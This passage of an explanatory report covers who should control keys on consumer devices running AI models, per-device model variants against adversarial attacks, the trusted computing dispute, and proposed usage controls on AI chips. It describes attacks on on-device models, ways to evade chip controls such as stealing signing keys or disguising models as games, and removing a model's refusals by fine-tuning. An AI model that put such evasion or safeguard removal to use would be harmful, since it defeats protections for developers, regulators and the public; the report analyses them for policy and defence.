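Separate keys also make revocation possible. When a maker learns that someone has extracted a device's key, it can set its servers to reject that key and stop sending updates and new models to that device. Revoking a key that all the devices shared would also cut off every honest customer. But revocation cannot recall weights that someone has already copied.

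To revoke the right key, the maker has to know which device leaked. A developer can put a slightly different pattern, or fingerprint, into the weights on each device and look for it in copies that turn up online. Oesch and colleagues caution that the fingerprint has to survive fine-tuning and attackers who compare several copies, and must not point to an innocent customer. A fingerprint can't stop a thief who uses the model privately.

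#### Giving each device a different model

Copied weights also help attackers fool other people's devices, as the SafetyCore study showed. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether small differences between devices can prevent this. Its system, VeilNN, turns one trained model into a different version for each user. VeilNN inserts artificial neurons whose effects cancel out, and it splits, adds and merges layers without changing their output. It also changes the weights slightly, which shifts the boundaries between the model's possible answers. As a result, an altered picture that just crosses a boundary on one device may not cross it on another.

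The team tested image classifiers with five methods of making deceptive pictures. On average, 49.19% of the attacks prepared on one device failed on the others, so about half still worked. In the best case, 81.19% failed. The study's conclusion describes the average as a reduction in the attackers' success rate, but the team defined it as the share of attacks that failed.

That is still better than the alternatives tested. Adversarial training, which shows a model deceptive pictures in advance, stopped none of these attacks, because the attacker could study the trained model too. Retraining a separate model for each device came closest. As the researchers made the attacks stronger, the share stopped fell from 44.29% to 29.83% with retraining and from 56.92% to 35.29% with VeilNN. Retraining for every customer would also be far too expensive. VeilNN's versions lost an average of 3.29% in accuracy.

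VeilNN's defence depends on keeping the original model secret. An attacker with one captured device succeeded against other devices 45.51% of the time, compared with 80.03% for an attacker with the original model. A developer who uses VeilNN therefore has to protect its servers particularly well.

*Mind Your Boundaries* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a second study by much of the same team, got better results with a simpler change. It treats each row of weights as an arrow and changes the arrow's direction but not its length. For example, changing the weights 3 and 4 to 3.2 and 3.84 turns the arrow but keeps its length almost exactly 5. The method stopped 68.68% of attacks on average, compared with 22.32% for the best competing defence, and reduced accuracy by about 1%. When the researchers also compressed the models, as phone makers usually do, the share of attacks stopped fell to 59.63%.

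An attacker who buys several devices is a more serious problem. If each device has the original weights plus its own random changes, averaging 100 copies would reduce the random part to about a tenth and bring the attacker close to the original. Zhang and colleagues recognise this danger, and VeilNN rearranges the layers partly to make copies hard to compare. Oesch and colleagues want tests to show how protection declines as an attacker captures more devices, which is the right measure for a product anyone can buy. Developers would also have to test, sign and update every version. Giving each device a different model doesn't help if all the devices share a key or a software flaw.

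#### Noticing a problem and carrying on safely

A maker can look for altered devices by sending them test inputs with known answers. If someone has altered a security camera to misidentify 1 picture in 100, a test with 300 random pictures has a 95% chance of revealing at least one error. If the camera fails only when it sees one particular face, the same test will almost certainly miss the problem. A compromised device might also detect the test inputs and answer them correctly, since anyone who has extracted the original model can work out the expected answers.

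Offline devices can't take these tests or prove what software they are running. Oesch and colleagues want makers to decide in advance what these devices may keep doing. One sensible rule is to keep the functions that people depend on and suspend those that would give an attacker something new. A heart monitor could keep measuring and sounding its alarm but refuse new software. A drone could fly home but not accept another mission, and a phone could keep its current model but not receive a new one.

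If someone may have copied the device's old key, a signature from that key proves little when the device reconnects. If the chip can't create a new key that the maker has reason to trust, the owner may have to send the device in for repair or replace it.

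## Who should hold the keys to a consumer device?

Suppose a thief steals a phone and tries to load an altered operating system onto it. Secure boot blocks the attempt because the thief can't sign the system. It blocks the owner from loading their own operating system for the same reason, since the chip checks only the signature and has no way to identify the owner.

Who benefits from a device's security depends on who holds the signing key and whether the owner can add another. It also depends on who is allowed to demand remote attestation, a signed report of what the device is running, and reject the device based on it. An employer can use that report to check whether a virus has altered its laptops, but a video service can also use it to turn away customers who have installed copying tools.

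### Why makers and developers want to keep the keys

Makers mainly argue that customers are safer when the maker holds the keys. Most people can't judge whether an operating system is sound, and a fraudster could talk someone into approving a bad one by phone. Google's Play Integrity service tells an app what kind of phone it is running on. Google's *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration* lists the threats the service should catch, including altered apps, emulated phones, unpaid copies and devices without recent security updates. *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) mentions Google's suggestion that apps using these features see 80% less unauthorised use. That figure comes from the company that runs the service, and an unpaid copy harms the app's publisher rather than the phone's user.

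Makers can also point to theft. If a lock survives a complete reinstallation, a stolen phone is worth little more than its parts.

Some restrictions on a device protect people other than its owner. Anderson (2003), in *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, credits Roger Needham, who directed Microsoft's research in Europe, with the example that a car's owner shouldn't be able to turn back the odometer before selling the car. Altering driver-assistance software is more serious because the owner may accept the risk to themselves but can't accept it on behalf of pedestrians.

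Model developers want to be paid for weights that cost a great deal to train, and they may not put their best models on phones if any customer can copy them. They also want content filters and trained refusals to stay in place for every user, including those who would rather remove them. A lock can keep these safeguards in place only for models whose weights are secret.

### Why owners want them

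Repair is the most familiar reason for owners to hold the keys. Microsoft, for example, paired each Xbox One with its disc drive, which makes the drive hard to replace. Anderson describes the same practice in printers, whose makers have put chips in ink cartridges since 1996 so that the printer can reject refilled ones. The chips also keep out competitors, because the printer can reject their cartridges even when they are perfectly good.

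Owners also want to keep using devices that the maker has abandoned. Once the maker stops signing updates, nobody else can fix a flaw in a locked phone's operating system, however simple the fix. The signature check can also become outdated. In December 2026, US security agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptographic systems now in use, but *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Google's Pixel 11 has hardware support for start-up signatures designed to resist quantum computers, while earlier Pixels rely on older schemes, according to *First Google and US govt, now GrapheneOS isn't playing around with security* (Simons, 2026). If anyone broke a scheme built into a phone's boot ROM, the maker couldn't replace it, and both thieves and owners could sign any software they wanted.

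Privacy and research also depend on access. An owner who controls the operating system can see what data it sends elsewhere and block it. The researchers who examined Google's picture filter and Apple's on-device models had to extract the files first. If they had failed, the public would have had to rely on the companies' own accounts of what those models do.

The conflict of interest is worst when the device holds evidence, such as the camera recordings that helped motivate the Berlin team's attack on Tesla's Autopilot computer. After a crash, the driver, the victims and the maker may disagree about who was at fault, and if the maker holds the only keys, it controls what the others can see.

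### The trusted computing dispute

People were arguing about who should hold a device's keys long before phones ran AI models. In the early 2000s, an alliance of Microsoft, Intel, IBM, HP and AMD, now called the Trusted Computing Group, proposed to build the TPM into ordinary PCs. Microsoft planned new Windows software, code-named Palladium, that would use it. The companies called their approach trusted computing.

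Anderson asked "security for whom?" and argued that the design would move ultimate control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote the software running on it. In his example, a law firm wants to switch from Microsoft Office to a free rival. In 2003, it only had to install the program, train its staff and convert its files. But if a thousand clients had sent it documents locked to Office, it would need permission from each of them to convert them, and Microsoft could raise its prices because the firm couldn't easily switch.

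Owners could switch the chip off. Anderson thought this would be little comfort, since the chip would then stop releasing the keys to their files and bank accounts. He warned that by 2008 the consequences of switching it off might be intolerable.

Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, preferred to call trusted computing "treacherous computing". In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, he imagines a manager who emails an employee a risky order. A month later, when the plan backfires, the email has expired and the employee can't prove who made the decision. Stallman accepted that the hardware had harmless uses, but he thought people could get the same benefits without it.

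The danger came later than Anderson had feared, and on phones rather than PCs. In a 2015 postscript, Stallman wrote that the TPM had failed as a tool for copy protection and that there was no immediate reason to avoid it. He changed his mind in a 2022 postscript because the newer TPM 2 supports attestation and Google's checks were already keeping some banking apps off modified Android phones.

Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, tried to fix the design rather than reject it. In *Trusted Computing* (2003), he welcomed hardware that isolates programs from each other, protects what people type and seals keys to particular software. He objected that owners could decline to send an attestation report but could never send an inaccurate one. At the time, some banking websites required Microsoft's browser, and customers using other browsers got in by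 making their browsers identify themselves as Microsoft's. With attestation, those banks could have shut these customers out.

### How owner override would work

Schoen's remedy was a function called owner override. Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002) had described an early version, after people working on trusted computing asked how to redesign it to serve users. The technical version in Schoen's *Give TCPA an Owner Override* changes one step of the attestation exchange, the contents of the signed report:

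1. A website asks the PC for a report and sends a fresh random number.
2. The owner, who must be physically at the PC, tells the TPM which measurements to report. These could be the measurements of the browser the site demands.
3. The TPM signs a report with the chosen values in place of the real ones.
4. The site finds a valid signature and approved software, and lets the owner in.

A virus can't carry out the second step because it can't prove that the owner is present, so a report would still reveal changes the owner didn't know about. At work, the employer owns the PCs and would hold the override password.

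| Who changed the software | Ordinary attestation | With owner override |
|---|---|---|
| A virus | The other party can see the change | The other party can see the change |
| An employee, on the employer's PC | The employer can see the change | The employer can see the change |
| The owner, to use a rival browser | The website can refuse the owner | The owner can hide the change |
| The owner, to copy a model's weights | The developer can withhold the key | The owner can hide the change and obtain the key |

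An unsigned blog post, *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003), compared this to fixing digital certificates by letting anyone forge them. It argued that if owners can falsify the report, the EFF might as well ask the companies to drop attestation.

That goes too far, because a bank looking for viruses on an honest customer's PC would still learn something useful. But the objection is right wherever the owner may be the attacker. A model developer would get the same report from an approved phone and from an altered one whose owner wants the weights, so the developer would have no reason to trust either. Schoen admitted that the override would prevent people from controlling how their data is used once they send it to an adversary's computer, and that it would do nothing against cheating in online games. He thought this was acceptable, since PCs had never offered either protection.

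In *Owner Override*, the lawyer Stefan Bechtold (2003) found that Schoen's override would also do too little in some cases. A service could refuse to deal with programs that don't know a certain secret, and the maker could seal that secret to its own program. A rival program would still be shut out, because the override changes what the TPM reports but doesn't unseal anything. If a phone maker sealed a model's key inside each phone at the factory, the override wouldn't release it, but an owner could use the override to obtain a key that the developer sends later.

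According to Schoen, the companies resisted the idea. It never became part of the TPM standard. Princeton CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing* endorsed the proposal, but one reader asked why owners needed the companies' help at all, given how quickly hackers had produced modchips for games consoles. The Xbox One resisted hacking for twelve years, which suggests that owners can't count on hackers to give them control.

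### What phones allow in late 2026

An iPhone's owner can't add a signing key, but a Pixel's owner can. They first unlock the bootloader, which erases the phone's data so that a thief can't use the procedure to read it. They then install another operating system, add its developer's public key and lock the phone again. Secure boot then protects the new system much as it protected the old one.

GrapheneOS, a version of Android designed for privacy and security, works this way. Few of its users hold the signing key themselves, but they have chosen who does. So far it officially supports only Pixel phones, with a Motorola model due in 2027.

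The owner's next obstacle is the apps. Play Integrity sorts phones into three levels, and each app maker decides which one to demand.

| Level | What the phone must show on Android 13 or later | GrapheneOS |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | It is a physical Android device; the bootloader may be unlocked | Passes |
| Device | The bootloader is locked and the phone runs a system that Google has certified | Fails |
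| Strong | The same, plus a security update from the past year | Fails |

Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* says the company can't assure the security of an uncertified phone. This position is reasonable for an unknown system, because an app has no other way to tell a careful modification from a fraudster's.

Security is a weaker reason to exclude GrapheneOS. Google Wallet refuses to make contactless payments on it, and the project calls this a "phony security check" that lets through phones that haven't been patched in over a decade. Google's own rules partly support the complaint. Keverenge (2026) notes in *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives* that phones with Android 12 or older can pass even the strongest level without recent updates. GrapheneOS makes a similar charge against Revolut, a financial app that it says blocks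 GrapheneOS users on security grounds. Horne (2026) reports in *GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut* that the project replied that Revolut still supports Android 9, from 2018. GrapheneOS claims to be far more secure than Google's own system. That is the project's assessment of its own product, but GrapheneOS could fall short of it and still be safer than an unpatched phone.

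GrapheneOS proposes that apps use Android's hardware attestation directly. Its *Attestation compatibility guide* explains that the signed report includes a fingerprint of the key that approved the operating system. GrapheneOS publishes its fingerprints for each Pixel model, and a bank could add them to its approved list. This differs from owner override because the report stays accurate and the bank accepts more than one fingerprint.

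The European Payments Initiative, which runs the payment service Wero, disagrees that this would be enough. In autumn 2026, users reported that a Dutch bank's app had begun to block Wero payments on systems such as GrapheneOS. According to a letter that one of them reposted, the Initiative says hardware attestation can show where a key was made but can't verify the app or the running operating system. The anoni.net community's *Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026) presents both accounts without concluding which is right.

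Both seem partly right. The hardware report GrapheneOS describes identifies the app and the operating system that started, which the letter overlooks, but it can't show that nobody has taken over the system since. Play Integrity's strongest level relies on the same hardware report, so it has much the same limitation, although Google adds other signals about the device and the app. These may help catch fraud, but they don't give a bank a reason to reject an approved, fully updated alternative operating system.

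Such checks are still less common than the dispute suggests. MacDonald and Herwig searched 125,421 apps in April 2025. Only 13.3% of apps with at least a million downloads contained code for Play Integrity or its predecessor, SafetyNet. The share among banking apps was 10.3%, and three-quarters of those referred only to SafetyNet, which Google had already shut down. An app can also contain the code without blocking any users. But if an owner's banking app won't run on a phone, that alone may make the phone impractical.

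GrapheneOS also alleges that Google pressures phone makers not to let owners unlock their bootloaders, and it expects Google to eventually lock Pixels. *GrapheneOS Accuses Google of Kneecapping Android Partners With Pixel Exclusives* (Rudra, 2026) reports these claims, but the evidence is the project's own word.

### What the law says

In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 generally forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. The law covers phones and cars because their software is copyrighted. Congress wrote some permanent exemptions into the law, and the Librarian of Congress can add temporary ones every three years (U.S. Copyright Office, *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control*, 2024).

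The 2024 round produced more than two dozen exemptions from the ban on bypassing digital locks, according to the Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). They allow owners to run software of their choice on phones, repair many consumer devices and do security research in good faith. A new exemption lets vehicle owners access operational data from their own cars, which might help drivers who need evidence about a crash. Repair campaigners also had to defend older exemptions. In TechNation, Nathan Proctor of the consumer group U.S. PIRG wrote that it was still legal to bypass locks to fix medical equipment, despite significant opposition from manufacturers.

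The temporary exemptions cover circumvention but not the sale of tools for it. An owner may therefore have the right to unlock a device but no lawful way to buy the tools. Anderson similarly complained that European rules on reverse engineering gave people the right to try but not to succeed.

The Copyright Office refused to recommend an exemption for research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. It took no position on the research itself and said the request fell outside section 1201, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). This leaves the legal status of on-device models unclear. The security research exemption may cover someone who decrypts a model on their own phone, and it isn't obvious that a table of weights is a copyrighted work.

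Petitions for the next round were due on 24 August 2026, and the Copyright Office published its proposed rule on 28 October. Any exemptions it renews will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

European Union law puts more of the duty on makers. The repair directive (2024/1799) has applied since 31 July 2026. Makers of the listed products, which include phones and tablets, must offer repairs and may not use hardware or software to impede them without a legitimate reason. Protecting intellectual property can be such a reason, so a maker could still try to defend a lock that way. The list as adopted leaves out cars, cameras and games consoles. A separate regulation on phones and tablets, in force since June 2025, requires makers to offer any updates they issue at no charge until at least five years after they stop selling a model.

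The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) sets security requirements for most products with software, though not for cars, which have their own rules. Under the text adopted in 2024, makers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026 and must meet the main requirements from 11 December 2027. They will have to fix flaws throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years.

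The Act's wording doesn't require manufacturers to lock devices, though it is sometimes taken as a reason to do so. Products must protect their programs and settings against changes "not authorised by the user", which doesn't rule out changes the user does authorise. An owner who alters their own phone doesn't legally become its manufacturer, but a shop that substantially modifies phones and sells them may take on a manufacturer's duties. None of these EU laws requires a manufacturer to let owners install another operating system.

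### What the two sides disagree about

Schoen and the blogger who attacked his proposal agreed on what it would do, but disagreed about whether a device's owner should ever be treated as an adversary.

Who should hold the keys depends on who could be harmed if the owner changes the device. If a driver unlocks heated seats, Tesla loses a sale, but if a driver alters the braking software, someone could die. Makers tend to defend every lock by citing functions like braking, while owners tend to object to them all because of cases like the seats. A maker could lock the two functions separately, and would then have to justify each lock.

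The sides also disagree about whether customers have consented. The blogger argues that nobody has to accept a service that demands attestation, just as holidaymakers know that they can only eat at local restaurants. Some trusted computing developers had already made this argument, and Schoen had rejected it in his report. He expected people to face enormous pressure to accept attestation once the services they need demanded it. Contactless payments on GrapheneOS suggest that this pressure depends on competition. According to Keverenge, users in Europe, Australia and Japan can use other payment apps, while those in North America, about 35% of the total, have few alternatives.

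Owners' advocates don't agree among themselves either. Stallman rejects attestation to companies altogether, and argues in *What Does It Mean for Your Computer to Be Loyal?* that users must be able to replace any software that someone else can replace. GrapheneOS accepts attestation and wants to be on the approved list. That would help its users, but someone who builds their own operating system would have a key that no bank recognizes.

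### Which compromises could work

Letting owners add their own keys is the most convincing compromise, because Pixel phones already allow this without giving up secure boot. It can also protect the maker's secrets, because the chip can erase the key to the built-in model along with the personal data when the owner unlocks the phone. The owner then controls the hardware but can't use the model. A start-up warning can alert second-hand buyers that the phone runs a different system. This compromise doesn't help owners who want to change the built-in model or its filter, and it works badly for functions that could injure other people.

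Adding a key is of limited use if important apps then refuse the phone. Bechtold suggested a legal rule under which companies would always receive truthful reports but could refuse a device only for security reasons, so they couldn't turn away software as secure as what they accept. He worried that companies would pass off commercial motives as security, and that it might be hard to catch them. Google's treatment of old phones shows how a regulator could test a company's security claim, since a company that accepts an unpatched phone would struggle to explain why it refuses a patched one. Somebody would still have to assess the alternative systems, and small projects might not be able to pay for that.

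A shared European scheme called Unified Attestation would replace Google's decision with a list run by phone vendors. GrapheneOS opposes it as another gatekeeper, according to PiunikaWeb's *GrapheneOS calls on privacy focused app developers to boycott European Unified Attestation* (2026). The objection has merit, because the vendors would be judging their competitors' systems. But banks are unlikely to check dozens of operating systems themselves, so some common list may be unavoidable.

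Schoen warned that a maker could secretly build a chip that leaks its owner's keys. Open trust anchors such as OpenTitan may help with that problem, but they don't by themselves give owners control, because the maker can still make the device accept only the maker's key.

Makers could also let owners read more of a device's data without letting them change anything. For instance, a car maker could give each owner a key to their own car's recordings and keep the signing key for its driving software. This would resolve the Berlin team's complaint about crash data at no risk to other road users, although the recordings may show passers-by, whose privacy would need protecting.

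Makers lose the least money by unlocking devices when support ends, since they have mostly stopped earning from them by then. The last update could let the owner add a key after entering the passcode, so that unlocking wouldn't help thieves. The Cyber Resilience Act only encourages makers, in a non-binding recital, to consider releasing their source code when support ends, and source code is little use on a phone that runs only software the maker has signed. A bankrupt company can't sign a last update, so the maker would have to prepare it in advance and leave it with someone else. The old model's weights may still be valuable if newer products use them, in which case the update could delete them before unlocking the device. For a car, the maker might unlock the entertainment system and leave the driving computer locked, but then somebody would have to keep fixing the driving computer's flaws.

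## Should governments put usage controls in consumer AI chips?

Governments are also considering controls on how people use AI chips, mainly the accelerators in data centres. The idea grew out of US export controls, which restrict sales of the most powerful AI chips to China but provide no way to trace a chip once its first buyer resells it. Aarne and Petrie (2025) write in *Part III* of the FlexHEG study for ARIA that the US rules of October 2023 seem to have covered the right chips, and that widespread smuggling then replaced the legal workarounds.

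The case for governments asking for the same controls in gaming GPUs, phones and home computers is weak at present, largely because of how the controls work.

### What the proposals would add to a chip

The least intrusive proposal is location verification, which checks where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

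distance ≤ speed of light × reply time / 2

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending it a message. Light travels 3,000 km in that time, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away and can't be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 km away. Signals in real cables travel slower than that, and network equipment delays them further, so the chip is probably much closer than the limit.

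Location verification estimates how far a chip is from a server by timing the chip's signed reply. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive early, so the chip can seem farther away than it is but not closer. However, anyone who extracts the chip's signing key can have a computer in Singapore answer for a chip in Shanghai, and the TEE.fail attack showed that extracting such keys can be cheap. Location verification also doesn't show who is using the chip, since a customer abroad can rent it over the internet.

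Expiring licences go further, because a chip without a valid licence stops working. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design by James Petrie that spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls some circuitry that the chip needs and keeps a usage allowance, which falls with every authorised calculation. To renew the allowance, the chip needs a new licence signed by the issuer. The blocks check the signature with a public key fixed in the chip at the factory, and random numbers prevent the owner from reusing an old licence.

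Petrie's blocks need fewer than 40,000 transistors each, so 10,000 of them need at most 400 million. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, has 80 billion:

400 million / 80 billion = 0.005, or 0.5%

The circuitry would therefore be a small part of the chip. The design work would cost extra, and someone would have to run the licensing service for as long as people use the chips.

With so many blocks, an attacker who disables one frees only the circuitry that block controls. But the blocks are spread over the whole chip, with no single barrier around them. They also share a design, so one logical mistake could affect them all. Someone who stole the issuer's signing key could license any chip, and the issuer couldn't replace the matching public key in chips it had already sold.

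FlexHEG puts the controls in a separate guarantee processor, sealed into the same tamper-resistant enclosure as the accelerator. The guarantee processor monitors all instructions and data going to and from the accelerator, so it can count calculations or check the owner's claims about them. One processor is easier to seal than thousands of blocks, but a successful attack on it defeats the whole system. Ansari says nobody has published how much this monitoring would slow the accelerator.

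A cheaper option is to use the counters already in the H100, which record calculations, memory accesses and power use. Engineers designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined attacker.

Ansari rates 20 governance mechanisms by how close they are to use. For example, cloud companies could already give governments their billing records, but counting calculations securely on the chip still needs research. Ansari cites an earlier estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and 4 more years before enough chips have the feature, or about five and a half to eight years in total. Ansari warns that governments may not have that long, because the plan depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, which may not last.

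### What governments would use them for

Aarne and Petrie want these mechanisms to help guard against malicious use, loss of control over advanced AI, unsafe military AI, and a race that upsets the balance of power. Governments could put the hardware only in the chips that worry them most, or in all new data-centre accelerators.

Governments would also have to choose between verification and enforcement. With verification, the owner can run anything but may have to prove what the chip did. For example, a company could show that it had not trained a model above an agreed size. If it refused, other governments could impose sanctions. With enforcement, the chip blocks forbidden uses.

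Enforcement can follow fixed rules that apply equally to everyone, or an authority can restrict or even shut down particular devices as it sees fit. Petrie's blocks could be used either way, depending on how the issuer decides whose licences to renew.

### Who would try to get around the controls

Ansari sorts likely attackers into three tiers. The first, commercial actors, would include a cloud company that secretly exceeds a limit on training. The second, well-resourced non-state actors, would include a wealthy criminal group. The third is nation-states, which could use their own chip laboratories and order companies to help.

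No affordable enclosure is likely to keep out a determined state. Ansari therefore recommends making tampering detectable rather than trying to make it impossible. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons.

A private owner doesn't fit neatly into these tiers. Someone with a gaming PC has far less money than a state but has unlimited access to the machine and can copy a published attack.

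### Why inspection works better in data centres than in homes

Inspections can make up for imperfect seals if cheating requires many chips in a few known places. Aarne and Petrie propose a registry of AI chips, data centres and chip factories, with random visits to each. Inspectors would check that the registered owner still has each chip and that nobody has tampered with it. Chips could also record when they were switched off, and the owner would have to explain any gaps. Cameras could watch the racks between visits.

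Suppose inspectors check 1% of all registered chips at random and always notice tampering. A company that wants to train a large model in secret might have to alter 1,000 chips. The chance that inspectors check at least one of these is:

1 − 0.99<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 99.996%

If inspectors checked a random 1% of consumer graphics cards, someone who had altered one card would have a 99% chance of escaping inspection. If 100 million homes each had one card, these checks would take a million home visits. Many inspections would also be inconclusive, because people open computers for innocent reasons, such as replacing a fan. People also sell their cards or throw them away without telling a registry.

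Aarne and Petrie note that breaking rules on AI development would take many compromised chips, but a few would be enough to break rules on fine-tuning or running models. Extracting a secret model might take only one. Home computers are mainly useful for violations that need few chips, which random inspections are least likely to catch.

On-chip controls may also have flaws that nobody can repair, like the one in the original Xbox One's boot ROM. If researchers found such a flaw in a data-centre accelerator, inspectors could visit more often until the operator replaced the chips. Flawed graphics cards in people's homes would stay in use, and a government would find them very hard to recall.

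### The case for exempting consumer chips

Aarne and Petrie wrote in 2025 that Nvidia's best gaming cards were not dramatically less powerful for AI than its best data-centre GPUs, and were arguably better value. They still think governments can probably exempt consumer chips from usage controls, for several reasons.

Aarne and Petrie argue that a state or large company would find it hard to gather enough gaming GPUs in secret. The larger its share of the supply, the more noticeable its purchases would be, and data-centre inspections could reveal the cards. They also argue that nobody is likely to train a very powerful model across large numbers of home computers. An ordinary criminal might get a few cards, enough to run or fine-tune a model but not to train one at the frontier.

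Another reason against usage controls is that people already own huge numbers of graphics cards without them, and new restrictions would not affect those cards. A criminal could buy an older card, and older cards become more useful as developers compress their models.

Aarne and Petrie also consider most of the mechanisms they discuss poorly suited to consumer chips. For example, a limit on computing low enough to prevent someone from fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals would also interrupt many people's games. Removing Llama 2's refusals took an hour on one graphics card, and many people play games for longer than that in an evening.

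A chip could instead try to recognise AI work. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using measurements such as power use and network traffic. But nobody in that test was trying to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically tested the method against people who do. Recognising AI work would not show its purpose, since a hospital and a fraudster may run the same model in the same way.

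To prevent misuse more reliably, a government could require consumer chips to run only approved models. Every new or altered model would then need a signature, even a student's experiment or a slightly modified public model. The chip would also have to distinguish unapproved models from other software. Games and neural networks use much of the same arithmetic, so an owner could try to disguise an unapproved model as a game.

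#### The conditions for an exemption

Aarne and Petrie would exempt consumer chips only if governments made reasonable efforts to keep them out of large clusters. Inspectors could look for gaming cards in data centres, and governments could require distributors to show that a random sample of their cards went to ordinary customers. These checks would affect shops and large buyers, so nobody would have to monitor people at home.

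They also suggest making most consumer AI chips more like games consoles, which don't easily run arbitrary software. A government could encourage this with a small tax on chips that run any program or that have very fast network connections. Ordinary buyers could get a cheaper, more limited chip, and those who needed more could pay the tax.

A tax on fast connections seems the better option, because a large training cluster needs fast links and a gaming PC mostly doesn't. Taxing general-purpose chips would affect students, researchers and anyone who wants to install another operating system, and give makers another reason to lock their devices. Even a very strong console lock can eventually fail, as Microsoft's did, but having to break the lock on each console would make a large cluster expensive.

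### Does the growth of local AI change the answer?

The case for exempting consumer chips is weakest in its assumption about model weights. Aarne and Petrie expect that criminals with consumer GPUs would be unlikely to get the weights of powerful models if flexHEGs protected legitimate developers. But a guarantee processor in a data centre can't protect weights that a developer has published.

Models that run locally have also become much more capable, and how far they trail the best models depends on the task. One small model that Artificial Analysis tested on an iPhone did well at competition mathematics, but models of its size rarely finish long office and programming tasks. A sustained cyberattack is more like those long tasks than like competition mathematics. A data-centre system uses at least 35 times as much power as a phone, but more power doesn't translate directly into more capability,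 and better compression lets the same phone run a better model next year.

Aarne and Petrie reply that the same improvements also help whoever has the most computing power, so data centres should stay ahead and their owners could use stronger models to build defences against weaker ones. This works for some threats. A company could, for example, use a powerful model to find and repair software flaws before criminals with weaker models exploit them. The argument is less reassuring for biological weapons. If a home computer could one day help someone make a dangerous pathogen, a better model elsewhere would protect people only if it had already led to a working defence.

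Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of computing power might turn out to be a serious threat. Even then, they would rely on police and intelligence agencies with AI tools, since recalling existing consumer GPUs would be impractical. But the difficulty of a recall is also a reason to act early. If governments waited until home models were clearly dangerous, controls would come too late, whereas controls introduced now might be in most devices by then.

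That would be a good reason to start now if the controls worked. At present they can't distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones, and inspectors can't make up for weak seals on chips in people's homes. The controls would burden every buyer, while determined attackers would use older cards or break the controls. An exemption is better for now, but governments should reconsider it if small local models become able to cause mass harm.

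### What the US Chip Security Act would require

The US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) is the most important attempt to put some of these ideas into law. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with seven co-sponsors from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*.

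Congress then considered adding it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December. The text came out on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the bill, which was not yet law, would require businesses to track their chips to combat smuggling, and that the House could vote on it that week.

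Huizenga set out detailed rules in June in an amendment to the defence bill, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The December text may differ in places. Under the June version, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered products that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism must show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country such as China. It could take several forms:

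- regular inspections or stocktaking at the approved site
- signed statements from a US company, or another company that the department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- location verification with signals from a trusted server
- another method, or a combination, that gives similar confidence

A company could therefore comply without adding any new feature to the chip if the department accepted inspections. The amendment doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch, geofencing (which disables a chip outside an approved area) or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware, but it doesn't clearly forbid a kill switch. After a further study, the department could require stronger mechanisms.

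#### Does it cover any consumer product?

The June amendment excludes products that aren't "designed or marketed" for data centres, so ordinary consumer devices fall outside it.

| Product | Covered by the June text? |
|---|---|
| Data-centre GPU in a controlled export class, sold abroad | Yes |
| The same GPU, kept in the United States | No |
| Gaming GPU | No, unless its maker designs or markets it for data centres |
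| Phone, car or games console | No |
| Ordinary central processor (CPU) | No |

Earlier versions were less clear. A draft submitted to the US House of Representatives in July 2025 covered chips by export class, and it allowed but did not require the department to narrow the definition to products marketed for AI data centres. A gaming card powerful enough to fall into one of those classes might have needed tracking. In the June 2026 text, the exclusion is part of the definition.

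A separate amendment by Brian Mast of Florida, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (US House of Representatives, 2026), would require licences for chip exports to China and several other countries. It sets numerical performance limits but has the same exclusion, so a gaming card that exceeds the limits would still be exempt if its maker hadn't designed or marketed it for data centres.

The exclusion protects ordinary buyers, but it depends partly on how the maker markets a card. A smuggler could still buy gaming cards in bulk and build a cluster from them. Neither amendment includes Aarne and Petrie's condition that distributors show who bought a sample of the cards they sold, although other export rules may still apply.

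#### What supporters and critics want

The bill's supporters said in 2025 that the necessary technology already existed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip industry's trade group, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

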